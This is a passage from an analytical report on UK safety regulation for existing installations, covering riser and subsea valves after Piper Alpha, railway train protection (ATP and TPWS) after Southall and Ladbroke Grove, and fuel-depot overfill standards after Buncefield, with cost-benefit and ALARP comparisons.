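Each of Piper Alpha's pipelines had an emergency shutdown valve at the top of its riser, the section of pipeline that climbs from the seabed to the platform. The fire burst the Tartan riser on the seaward side of its valve, so closing the valve could not hold back the gas in the pipeline. The fireball was more than 150 metres across. Investigators also suspected that the valve on the Claymore line had failed to close and that the one on the oil line had closed only partly.

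Smoke cut off access to the lifeboats, so many of the 226 people on board gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters. After about 90 minutes the centre of the platform sagged, and the accommodation block soon fell into the sea. Only 61 people survived.

The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* covers a 2018 speech by Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry. He said Piper Alpha's managers had rejected seabed isolation valves and fireproofing for the platform's structure as impractical. Unlike the Coal Board in *Edwards*, they had considered the measures and refused them, although they knew what an explosion could do.

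### A fixed date for riser valves

The government acted on riser valves before Cullen reported. *The Offshore Installations (Emergency Pipe-line Valve) Regulations 1989* banned the use of any pipeline at least 40 millimetres across to carry flammable or toxic substances to an offshore installation unless its riser had a suitable emergency shutdown valve. Pipelines authorised after 12 July 1989 had to comply from construction, and all others from 31 December 1990. Owners of existing pipelines therefore had almost 18 months to comply, but had to meet the same standard as owners of new ones.

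A control signal had to hold the valve open, so that the valve would close by itself if the signal failed. It also had to be possible for the platform's emergency shutdown system to close the valve automatically and for a person standing beside it to close it. On most fixed platforms, the valve had to be above the highest wave the owner could reasonably expect, but as close to the base of the riser as was reasonably practicable. A low position leaves less pipe exposed on the seaward side. The crew had to be able to reach the valve safely for inspection every three months and for regular tests.

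Owners therefore had to fit the valve even if the platform was old or the work was expensive. Reasonable practicability affected the valve's exact position and its protection from fire, explosion and impact.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) includes an Aberdeen University survey in which 19 companies reported spending £465 million on the valves between 1988 and 1992, including £294 million in 1990. HSE put the cost to the whole industry at about £800 million, or roughly £4 million for each of the 192 risers that needed a new or relocated valve.

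Some operators missed the deadline. Hansard's *Offshore oil platforms* records that operators had fitted 164 of the valves, and that in 13 other cases work was under way or the pipeline was shut down. The government gave the remaining 16 pipelines temporary exemptions until 31 March 1991, with strict safety conditions. On that date 28 valves were still missing, 25 of them in the Brent field, where the operator had shut down all the affected pipelines (Hansard for 2 May 1991). Every valve was in place by December 1991.

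### A safety case for every platform

Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE and required the operator of every installation to submit a safety case that HSE had to accept. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), Barrell, the head of HSE's new offshore division, explains why formal acceptance was required. At the time, operators of onshore chemical sites only had to give HSE certain information, but offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. Barrell also thought that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they are isolated and an accident can escalate quickly.

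The operator had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks, and taken or planned measures to reduce them to a level as low as reasonably practicable. It could therefore rely on improvements it had not yet made. The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, and operators of existing installations had until 30 November that year to submit their safety cases. They could keep working while HSE assessed the cases, but from 30 November 1995 it was an offence to operate without an accepted one.

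Where a platform fell short, HSE raised the problem in a written "issue note". By the end of March 1995 it had issued 13 notes on problems that operators had to solve before it would accept the case, and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. Operators had resolved all but 43 of the 588.

Some notes led to substantial retrofits, costing from about £10,000 to £8 million. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another brought forward its safety upgrades by up to a year. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in the UK. HSE had also served one improvement notice, a legal order to correct a breach of the law.

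### Temporary refuges

A temporary refuge is a place where the crew can shelter from fire, explosion, smoke and gas while they try to control an accident or wait to leave. The safety case had to describe the refuge, the protected routes to it, the routes from it to the lifeboats or other means of escape, and the equipment inside for monitoring the accident and organising the evacuation. All of these were missing or inadequate on Piper Alpha, where people sheltered in an accommodation block that smoke had cut off from the lifeboats.

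Many platforms already had an accommodation block that could become a refuge. Operators could add fire protection to the block's walls, seal it against smoke, and give its ventilation and communications an emergency power supply. During its assessments, HSE made one operator improve the power supply to the refuge's ventilation and another add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats.

Every installation had to have a refuge, but the law did not prescribe a single design. Some companies complained during the consultation that the draft rules suited only large platforms. Barrell replied that each refuge would depend on the installation and its hazards, and that the operator had to show that its arrangements were adequate. A small platform that crews visited only occasionally could therefore have a much simpler refuge than one with 200 people on board.

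The 19 companies in the survey spent or planned to spend £202 million on refuges between 1992 and 1995, an average of nearly £11 million each. They allocated another £121 million to moving accommodation or building it separately. None reported spending on moving a riser away from the accommodation.

### Subsea isolation valves

A subsea isolation valve sits on the seabed, in the pipeline near the platform. It protects the crew when a riser breaks below the emergency shutdown valve, as the Tartan riser did. Once it closes, only the gas or oil between the valve and the platform can feed the fire. Piper Alpha's three gas pipelines held 1,990 tonnes of gas. With a closed seabed valve in each pipeline and 500 metres of pipe between the valve and the platform, about 28 tonnes would have been left to burn.

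At first the government intended to make these valves compulsory. In February 1990 the energy minister told Parliament he hoped to make regulations early in 1991 (Hansard for 1 February 1990). He listed the pipelines that already had them, most of which ran to Claymore or Tartan, and said companies proposed to fit them to at least 25 more. But Cullen recommended against an immediate requirement. The government followed his advice and instead required operators to show in their safety cases that they had adequate protection against pipeline hazards (Hansard, *Offshore installations*). By December 1991 operators had fitted subsea isolation to 40 pipelines.

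Cullen did recommend research into making the valves cheaper and more reliable, so that installing them would more often be reasonably practicable, according to the conference paper *Subsea pipeline isolation systems*. HSE and the operators' trade association carried out the research together.

Both problems are worse on an existing platform. To fit the valve, the operator has to stop the flow, clear the pipeline of oil or gas, and send down divers or remotely operated vehicles to cut the pipe and connect the valve. The valve then needs a control line from the platform and protection from anchors, fishing gear and falling objects. A valve that leaks or closes by accident can stop production, and repairing it on the seabed may require another diving operation.

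A shutdown may also affect other companies. Gas from Tartan crossed Piper Alpha on its way to MCP-01, so work on the pipeline into or out of the platform would have interrupted Tartan's exports. HSE's later cost-benefit rules would not count Tartan's losses, or most of the value of the operator's own delayed output, as costs.

Invented figures show why a seabed valve may be reasonably practicable on one platform but not on another. Suppose the valve costs £6 million to fit, fitting it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a diver, and it would prevent four in five of the deaths from a riser fire. Each platform has 15 years left. On the first, a fire that would kill 30 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. On the second, the riser is better protected and the chance is 1 in 20,000. The third is a small platform where people are seldom on board. The spending ceilings are based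 on £2 million per death prevented and a proportion factor of 10, without discounting.

| Platform | Deaths the valve averts each year | Spending ceiling | Time until the valve outweighs the risk to divers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed riser, large crew | 0.024 | £7.2 million | 15 days |
| Protected riser, large crew | 0.0012 | £360,000 | 10 months |
| Small platform, seldom occupied | 0.0002 | £60,000 | 5 years |

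Only the first operator has to fit the valve. The risk to divers would hardly affect that operator's decision, but on the small platform it would take a third of the platform's remaining life for the valve to prevent as much harm as its installation caused.

The compulsory refuge can make the seabed valve harder to justify. If a better refuge and better escape routes would save half of the 30 people on the first platform, the most the operator must spend on the valve falls to £3.6 million, and the operator can refuse to fit it. This argument holds only if the refuge outlasts the fire. A long pipeline can feed a fire for hours, and Piper Alpha's accommodation block was lost when the structure beneath it gave way. An operator that rejects the valve therefore has to show that the platform's structure would stand until everyone has been evacuated.

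### What the regime achieved

HSE compared the risks on 13 installations before and after the improvements in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three early platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction. The table compares them with the newest platform in the group, using the operators' estimates of a person's yearly risk of death:

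| Platform | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete platform, 1970 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Steel platform, 1978 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Another steel platform, 1978 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Steel platform, 1993 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 2,300 |

All three early platforms started above the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers, even with the figures halved to allow for crews' time ashore. They ended below the limit but still carried more risk than the new platform. One of the 1978 platforms remained almost twice as dangerous as the platform that opened 15 years later.

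The percentages are more reliable than the estimates behind them. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if their risks were typical, the whole industry would have expected about 50 deaths a year before the improvements, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either the operators overestimated the original risks or these platforms were unusually dangerous. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but it had not tested whether the sample was representative.

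The safety case regulations were only one of several causes of the improvements. Companies had started making improvements soon after the disaster, and the owners of the three early platforms were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. Most managers in the survey thought changes in attitudes, procedures and safety management mattered more than new equipment. Of 1,102 offshore workers who completed a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks.

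The survey team estimated that from 1988 to 1995 the industry spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on safety measures prompted by the disaster, of which the safety case regulations accounted for £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. Before the regulations, HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, mostly from a reduction in smaller accidents. By 1995 the surveyed companies could quantify less than £20 million of benefits, although all of them said there were others they could not quantify.

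### Whether existing platforms got off lightly

A minister told the House of Commons about a letter from the widow of a Piper Alpha victim, who feared that the press, the public and Parliament were forgetting about safety in the North Sea (Hansard, 7 March 1991). Some later evidence supports the view that the safety case regime was too lenient on existing platforms. Baily, an HSE inspector, reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) that HSE accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by the 1995 deadline. Baily explains that operators had too little time to finish the necessary improvements, so HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a programme of future work.

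By 1996 the market had changed, and operators trying to cut costs were reconsidering some of the measures that had earlier seemed worthwhile. HSE's inspectors had to assess complex technical arguments for alternatives to those measures. An operator that had promised a retrofit to get its safety case accepted could reopen the decision afterwards, which an owner could not do with the riser valves. However, breaking a commitment in an accepted safety case was an offence, and HSE had already used its powers to enforce one such commitment.

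HSE's analysis of a small sample of safety cases found that only about 10% of its issue notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest led to clearer explanations or more information. HSE argued that this figure understated the effect of assessment, because operators that expected a thorough assessment made improvements before submitting their cases. This is plausible, since the surveyed companies spent £780 million on physical improvements between 1992 and 1995, but nobody can tell how much they would have spent anyway.

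Many companies complained about the regulations. Drilling contractors said the regulations were a response to a fire on a large production platform and had little relevance to their rigs. One objected to writing separate safety cases for identical rigs, and managers at large and small companies thought the process produced too much paperwork.

The criticism that the regime was too lenient is stronger for the seabed valves than for the regime as a whole. An operator could use its own estimates of cost and risk to justify not fitting the one measure designed for the kind of failure that destroyed Piper Alpha. But requiring a valve on every pipeline would also have sent divers to platforms where it would have saved very few lives. The fact that HSE accepted every case does not show whether it challenged the operators' estimates hard enough.

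### The present rules

Every installation, whatever its age, still needs an accepted safety case showing that its risks are ALARP. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2005) replaced the 1992 regulations but carried over the safety cases that HSE had already accepted, so operators of old platforms did not have to start again. Regulations made in 2015 to implement an EU directive now cover most UK waters. Operators must keep their cases up to date as platforms age, and HSE's Key Programme 4 was about ageing platforms.

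HSE's *Pipelines integrity management inspection*, a guide for inspectors, tells pipeline operators to use technical advances in inspection and repair to keep the risk of failure as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Design management* treats major offshore modifications like new designs, as HSE does on land.

The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 still require riser valves on both old and new pipelines. But fitting the valves did not ensure that they kept working. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* describes operators that tested a failing valve repeatedly until it passed and then carried on as normal, and others that used a risk assessment to justify running a pipeline without a fully working valve. In December 2007 HSE wrote to every pipeline operator, asking them to carry out its recommendations on inspection and testing.

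## Train protection on Britain's railways

Offshore, the government ordered every owner to fit riser valves and left the costlier seabed valves to each operator's judgement. On the railways, ministers decided in 1995 not to fit the existing network with the costlier system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which brakes a train before it can pass a red signal. In 1999 they made a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), compulsory on both old and new lines.

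Both systems guard against drivers' mistakes. When a train passes a red signal, the industry records a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD. Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, counts 771 SPADs in 1994/95 and 596 in 1999/2000, but reports that they caused fewer than one fatal accident every two years. One such accident can kill dozens of people.

### How the two systems work

Drivers already had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Rail, the state-owned operator, installed between the 1950s and the 1980s. It sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a red signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. AWS cannot stop the train if the driver cancels the warning and then fails to brake.

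ATP supervises the train's speed continuously. Equipment on the track transmits the state of the signals ahead, and a computer on the train works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the driver goes faster, the computer applies the brakes, and the driver cannot override it. For a train that slows at a steady rate b, the highest safe speed at a distance d from the stopping point is

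**v = √(2 × b × d)**

A train that brakes at 12% of the acceleration due to gravity, about 1.18 metres per second squared, can be travelling at up to about 108 mph when it is 1,000 metres from a red signal and still stop in time. The limit falls to 77 mph at 500 metres and 34 mph at 100 metres. A real system adds safety margins.

TPWS checks the train only at particular places. A pair of loops on the track before the signal acts as a speed trap. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the signal is red and the train reaches the second loop before the timer finishes, the brakes come on. Another pair of loops at the signal applies the brakes to any train that passes it at red, whatever its speed. The train must then stop within the overlap, the stretch of track between the signal and the point where a collision could happen.

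Dyer reports that basic TPWS can stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the standard overlap of 200 yards if the train brakes at 12% of gravity. The train needs about 510 yards to stop, so the speed trap must trip its brakes roughly 310 yards before the signal. Without the speed trap, the loops at the signal could stop a train within the overlap only if it was travelling at about 46 mph or less. A train that entered the same speed trap at 125 mph would still be travelling at about 100 mph at the end of the overlap. About a third of Britain's track mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph, many trains could not brake at the required rate, and some overlaps were shorter than 200 yards.

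| Accident | ATP | TPWS |
|---|---|---|
| Train passes a red signal at up to about 74 mph | Prevents it | Usually prevents it where loops are fitted |
| Train passes a red signal at 125 mph | Prevents it | Slows the train but may not prevent a collision |
| Train takes a curve too fast | Prevents it | Helps only at speed restrictions with loops |
| Train runs into the buffers at a terminus | Prevents it | Reduces the risk where loops are fitted |
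| Faulty signal shows green when the line is blocked | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |
| Car stops on a level crossing, or a rail breaks | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |

Unlike the offshore riser valves, TPWS does not fail safe. A faulty unit may not apply the brakes, and the driver may not know it has failed. ATP can go wrong too, for instance if someone enters a better braking performance than the train has.

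### The refusal of 1995

In December 1988 a collision at Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people. Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, recommended that British Rail fit ATP across the network after trials on two routes. ORR's *Signalling system evolution and historical context* notes that ATP would not have prevented the crash, because a signalling fault caused it. Even so, Clapham and a fatal crash at Purley three months later helped persuade the industry and the government to consider ATP.

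British Rail ran the trials on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line. By 1994 it had shown that ATP worked and had calculated its cost. Fitting it across the network and running it for 20 years would have a net cash cost of about £759 million (Hansard (1996)). According to StrategicRISK, a magazine for risk managers, this was far more than Hidden had estimated and would have saved about 50 lives, at roughly £14 million each. The roads authorities were then willing to spend about £700,000 to prevent a death, and the railways about £2 million. ATP would therefore have cost 20 times the road value and seven times the rail value for each life saved.

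Seven is less than the proportion factor of 10 that HSE has used for the highest tolerable risks. But the accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, so the risk to an individual passenger was low. HSE had proposed a factor of 2 for low risks to the public. The railways' higher value for a prevented death probably also included some allowance for accidents that kill many people, so applying a high proportion factor as well would count part of that concern twice.

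Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, puts the cost of ATP at £482 million after discounting at 8% a year, the value of the prevented casualties at £25 million, and the value of the prevented damage and disruption at £32 million. Under HSE's rule for savings, the operator subtracts the £32 million from the cost, which leaves a net cost 18 times the value of the prevented casualties. Evans thinks the cost estimate was too low, which favoured ATP, but the 8% discount rate is higher than analysts would use today, which counted against it.

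The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, announced the refusal in March 1995 (Hansard, 1995). He accepted the advice of the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money. The Commission advised that ATP or an equivalent should be standard on new high-speed lines, including the Channel Tunnel link, and that the railway should fully consider it in any major resignalling. The two trial routes would keep their equipment.

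Here the concession to existing plant applies to a whole network. A new line needs signalling anyway, so its designer can include ATP from the start. On an existing line, engineers had to add ATP to working signals, with extra equipment on both the track and the trains. ATP gives a train no protection on a line without the track equipment, so the railway had to pay for much of the system before getting the full benefit.

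Mawhinney also asked for cheaper measures, as HSE's procedure for an old plant requires when the full upgrade costs too much. One was a device to remind drivers stopped at a red signal not to start off against it, which could provide up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. Another was an addition to AWS that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast, which became TPWS. HSE and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the tracks and signals, were also to work out where on the network ATP or a substitute might be worth its cost.

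### The cheaper system becomes compulsory

Engineers intended TPWS to be simple, cheap and quick to install. It reused much of the AWS equipment, which saved space and wiring on the trains. Dyer writes that the project lost momentum during rail privatisation, and that by the first trials in 1998 it had become much more complex and expensive than its designers had proposed. By 2001 its estimated cost was over £450 million.

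The government decided in 1998 to require train protection. *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (1999), which ministers signed on 30 July that year, ban anyone from running a train unless a protection system is in service on both the train and the track. ORR's *Train protection systems* describes the two permitted standards. Dutyholders must have at least TPWS, and must install the higher standard, which supervises speed continuously, wherever reasonably practicable. The regulations therefore set a minimum that dutyholders could not refuse on grounds of cost, but kept the usual ALARP test for the higher standard. They also phased out the oldest carriages.

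The railway had until the end of 2003 to fit TPWS, even to signals near the end of their life.

Whether TPWS would have passed the ALARP test is doubtful. Evans argues that Parliament sidestepped the question by passing specific regulations. The table gives his figures for both systems, with the net cost calculated by HSE's method in the last row:

| | ATP | TPWS |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the estimate | 1994 | 2002 |
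| Value of preventing a death | £784,000 | £1.25 million |
| Cost over 20 years | £482 million | £550 million |
| Prevented casualties | £25 million | £59 million |
| Prevented damage and disruption | £32 million | £40 million |
| Total benefit for each £1 of cost | 12p | 18p |
| Net cost ÷ value of prevented casualties | 18 | 8.6 |

In its own assessment of the regulations, HSE valued a prevented death on the railways at £2.65 million (Hansard (2002)). At that value, the net cost of TPWS falls to about four times the value of the prevented casualties. That ratio would be within a proportion factor of 5 or more but would exceed HSE's factors of 2 and 3 for lower risks.

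TPWS was not clearly better value than ATP. Evans discounted the ATP figures but not the TPWS figures. Without discounting, ATP's £57 million of benefits would be about £116 million, assuming they were spread evenly over the 20 years. That is 15p of benefit for each £1 of the £759 million cash cost, close to the 18p for TPWS. The stronger arguments for TPWS were that it cost less in total and could be installed sooner.

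Installing TPWS also weakened the case for ATP. If TPWS removed two-thirds of the harm, ATP's benefit on the 1994 figures would fall from £57 million to £19 million, or 4p of benefit for each £1 spent. A temporary refuge can weaken the case for a seabed valve in the same way.

Evans also argues that the gross disproportion test itself is out of date. Edwards's widow received £984 in compensation, worth about £27,000 in 2009, when the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million. He thinks the judges in 1949 could reasonably ask for a large margin because the only money values they had were so low, but that the margin is no longer needed. ORR has replied that Parliament would have worded the 1974 Act differently if it had wanted a different test. By Evans's figures, both systems cost more than five times their benefit, so the dispute does not affect his verdict on either.

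Other countries have also required train protection even where it cost more than its safety benefits were worth. The US Congress ordered an equivalent system in 2008, the year a collision at Chatsworth in California killed 25 people. The US railway regulator estimated a safety benefit of five cents for each dollar of cost. Evans attributes such decisions partly to a belief that operators should prevent every preventable accident, whatever the cost. He adds that passengers and the industry widely supported TPWS, though its costs probably fell mainly on taxpayers through subsidies.

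### Southall

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western high-speed train ran through signals at Southall, west London, at 125 mph and hit empty freight wagons crossing its path. Seven passengers died. Railway Gazette reports that the driver was packing his bag on the cab floor.

The train ran on one of the two trial routes and carried ATP, which would have prevented the collision, but nobody had switched it on. AWS was also off, because of a fault that staff had reported but nobody had repaired. Great Western's AWS equipment was then developing almost ten faults a week. Dyer writes that before the crash there was neither the will nor the commitment to bring the trial system into full use, and that the company had nearly abandoned it.

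The Southall accident has little bearing on the decision not to fit ATP elsewhere. The train already had ATP, so the retrofit cost no longer counted, and the operator had only to maintain the equipment and train drivers to use it. Great Western Trains pleaded guilty to an offence under the 1974 Act, and the judge fined it £1.5 million, then a record for a health and safety offence. The company afterwards brought ATP into regular operation, though the system remained unreliable.

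TPWS would not have prevented the crash, because the train was travelling too fast for it. The government still decided the following year to make TPWS compulsory.

### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, two months after ministers signed the regulations, a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station, and collided almost head-on with a Great Western high-speed train. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. The commuter train's driver had joined the industry that February. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, criticised Thames Trains' training.

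The collision happened on a line where British Rail had tried out ATP, but Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit the system to its trains. Railway Gazette reported that Cullen found that decision "reasonable". Either ATP or TPWS would have prevented the collision.

Critics took the two crashes as proof that the 1995 refusal was a mistake. The crashes killed 38 people, about three-quarters of the number British Rail had expected ATP to save, apparently over 20 years. Even so, Evans told BBC News (1999) after Ladbroke Grove that the decision had been correct.

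The arithmetic partly supports him. Even if ATP would have saved twice as many lives as British Rail estimated, it would have cost about £7 million per life, ten times the road value and 3.5 times the rail value. Two bad accidents close together are weak evidence about the average, because such crashes are rare and the number of deaths varies widely. But 3.5 is much closer to a proportion factor that HSE might apply, so the conclusion depends more on which value and factor are used than it did in 1994.

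StrategicRISK writes that Ladbroke Grove would never have happened if the railway had installed ATP straight after the trials. This assumes that British Rail or its successors could have fitted it to the Thames fleet in under five years. British Rail had taken some three decades to fit AWS, but the railway later installed TPWS in about two years under a legal deadline. The Independent reported in 1999 that most observers blamed the cost-benefit analysis less than the lack of a single authority that could insist on ATP.

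### The joint inquiry

Cullen held a joint inquiry into train protection with John Uff, the engineer and barrister who had led the Southall inquiry, and they reported in March 2001. Some witnesses wanted the government to abandon TPWS and bring forward the European Train Control System (ETCS), a new form of ATP that European law would require on many lines. Cullen and Uff concluded that cancelling TPWS would not make ETCS arrive any earlier. They recommended going ahead with TPWS despite "considerable reservations" about its effectiveness, and estimated that it would make deaths from SPADs about two-thirds less likely.

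They also recommended against any significant extension of British Rail's ATP. Its technology was already old and incompatible with ETCS, so the railway would have had to replace it on the lines covered by European law. A national ATP system finished around 2000 might therefore have had much less than 20 years in which to repay its cost, a limit the 1994 study had not needed to consider.

Cullen and Uff accepted that ATP in any form would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support, but thought that the analysis should not be the only criterion. They argued that the public regards a catastrophic rail crash as so abhorrent that ministers may reasonably pay more to prevent one. Later research gives this argument limited support. Evans cites studies in which people placed about the same value on preventing a death on the railways as on the roads, even after Ladbroke Grove.

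The joint inquiry's strongest argument for regulation was that, because of the industry's structure, no company could require a system that was not reasonably practicable. Railtrack could not impose such a requirement on other companies. Without regulation, companies would prefer to fit ETCS when their signals and trains wore out, which could delay it by 30 years. According to Dyer, Cullen and Uff wanted regulations to set a timetable under which, by 2010, ETCS would protect every train that ran above 100 mph. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* gives 2008 for the routes on which such trains run.

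### The record since

The railway finished installing TPWS in 2003. Evans found no ATP-preventable fatal accidents between then and early 2012. If such accidents would otherwise have happened once every two years, the highest rate that fits Dyer's account, about four would have been expected in those eight years, with about a 2% chance of none. Their absence is therefore good evidence that the risk fell, but it doesn't establish by how much. The chance of eight years without one is about 1 in 5 if the risk fell by 60% and nearly 1 in 2 if it fell by 80%. Better driver training and other measures may also have contributed.

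Before fitting was complete, the industry estimated that TPWS would remove more than 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent (Hansard 2002). A more recent estimate in Railway Gazette is that TPWS reduces the risk from the accidents ATP is meant to prevent (SPADs, speeding and buffer collisions) by 60%. If the two estimates are comparable, TPWS has achieved less than the industry predicted. The regulations do not require loops at every signal, and TPWS covers about 40% of the network, mostly at dangerous places such as signals protecting junctions.

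Britain has introduced ETCS much more slowly than Cullen and Uff recommended. ORR says the industry closed or addressed all 28 recommendations on train protection from the Southall and Ladbroke Grove inquiries. However, the deadline for fast trains passed long ago, and ETCS and other forms of ATP still cover only limited sections of the main line. In 2009 Britain had ATP on 4.2% of its track, compared with 47% in France, 90% in Germany and 99% in the Netherlands.

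ORR expects all main line routes to have ATP eventually. Its account of signalling, still on its website in 2026, describes pressure to install the new technology only when existing equipment wears out, because this is cheaper. Cullen and Uff had feared this approach. It also leaves drivers dealing with several signalling systems in one journey, which ORR would prefer to avoid. Coordination is harder because Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, owns the track equipment while leasing companies own many of the trains, and ETCS needs equipment on both.

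TPWS has consequently far outlasted its planners' expectation that ETCS would replace it by 2009, and ORR now expects it to stay for many more years. On Evans's figures, its benefits are about £5 million a year, which would have totalled only £30 million by the end of 2009 but had passed £110 million by 2026. The longer life also strengthens the case for TPWS Plus, which has extra loops that can stop faster trains. Cullen and Uff had suggested it for high-speed lines if trials went well. An engineer who assessed those loops in 2001, assuming ETCS was a few years away, would have counted only a fraction of the years in which they could help. An owner who extends a plant's life ten years at a time undercounts the benefits of safety improvements in the same way.

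Ageing equipment is now a further problem on the trial routes. On the Chiltern line, ATP has become less reliable and trains depend increasingly on TPWS. Sotera Risk Solutions' *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy* compares the options, which include more TPWS loops and two versions of ETCS. On the Great Western, Smart (2015) examined whether enhanced TPWS could replace the old ATP if ETCS was not ready in time. Either route could have less protection than it had in the 1990s. The 1999 regulations require the higher standard wherever it is reasonably practicable, so an operator that let ATP lapse would have to show that neither repairing it nor installing ETCS was reasonably practicable.

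## Fuel depots after Buncefield

After an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005, regulators and the fuel industry made a similar distinction to the one ministers had made on the railways, but through agreed guidance instead of new regulations. They expected every large petrol tank, old or new, to have reliable protection against overfilling, but accepted that the walls and drains that catch spills at old depots might fall short of the standard for new ones.

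### How Tank 912 overflowed

HSE and the environment agencies jointly enforce the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) as the Competent Authority. They could not publish the root causes of the Buncefield explosion until the criminal trials had ended. *Competent Authority publishes Buncefield* (MacDonald, 2011) announced the findings to the industry that February.

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* begins with a delivery of petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, on the evening of 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, and the control room display froze while the tank went on filling. The supervisors relied on the gauge's three alarms to control filling, but all three depended on its reading, so none could sound.

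The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Staff tested it by moving a lever, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor that installed the switch thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch after a test.

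Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. In the still air it formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

Each tank stood in a bund, a walled enclosure meant to hold a spill. In the three worst bunds, the joints between concrete sections had no waterstops (strips set into the concrete to block leaks), and the fire destroyed the sealant. Fuel, foam and firewater leaked out, and the site's drains and catchment areas could not contain them. Pollutants entered the chalk aquifer beneath the depot but did not affect the drinking water supplied from it.

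At Buncefield, as with ATP at Southall, the operator had the protection but did not keep it working. Old equipment was not the main problem, since the high-level switch was only 17 months old. Simply fitting an independent shut-off would not have prevented the accident, because an upgrade also had to ensure that the shut-off worked. More frequent tests might not have helped, because the test itself could disable the switch. The gauge had stuck 14 times between the end of August and the accident, and nobody had found out why.

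The bunds also fell short of requirements that predated the explosion. The operator of Tank 912 had claimed in its safety report that it complied with industry codes, which required impermeable, fire-resistant joints. A neighbouring company had built its bund in 2002 to a specification for a liquid-retaining structure but left out the waterstops. The courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

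### From a safety alert to an agreed standard

In February 2006 the Competent Authority asked all operators of COMAH fuel depots to review their safety, as the government paper *The Buncefield Investigation* records. A joint group of regulators and industry, the Buncefield Standards Task Group (BSTG), then wrote the first set of standards. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, published in July 2007, BSTG's chair acknowledged that much work remained.

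The Major Incident Investigation Board, which led the official inquiry, made 25 recommendations in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. It wanted every depot of the Buncefield type, with no exception for old tanks, to have an automatic system to prevent overfilling that was physically and electrically separate from the gauge. It wanted new sites to meet the revised standards for bunds and drainage in full. Operators of existing sites could agree plans with the Competent Authority to upgrade in phases to "as close to new plant standards as is reasonably practicable".

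The Process Safety Leadership Group, which succeeded BSTG and included trade unions, turned these recommendations into detailed guidance. Ramsden (2010), in *Buncefield Process Safety Report*, notes that its final report appeared on the fourth anniversary of the explosion. In that report, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the Group covers petrol tanks with walls over 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. It sorts depots into three classes:

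| Depot | Overfill protection | Bunds and drainage |
|---|---|---|
| New or substantially modified, storing petrol | In full | In full |
| Existing, storing petrol | In full, with one exception | In full, but with easier standards for many existing features |
| Existing, storing other liquid fuels | Take account of good practice | So far as is reasonably practicable |

Like other good practice, the guidance is not law. The Group accepts that full compliance may not be reasonably practicable at an existing site. In that case, the operator and the Competent Authority decide how much compliance is enough.

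### What the overfill standard requires

Every petrol tank covered by the guidance should have an overfill prevention system with a safety integrity level (SIL) of at least 1. The SIL measures how reliably an automatic safety system works when needed. A SIL 1 system cuts the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 2 system by a factor of 100 to 1,000. BS EN 61511, the standard for such systems, defines these levels and has its own provision for older systems.

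The overfill prevention system should "preferably be automatic" and physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. It can close the supply line or divert the petrol to another tank. The Investigation Board had asked for automatic operation without that qualification.

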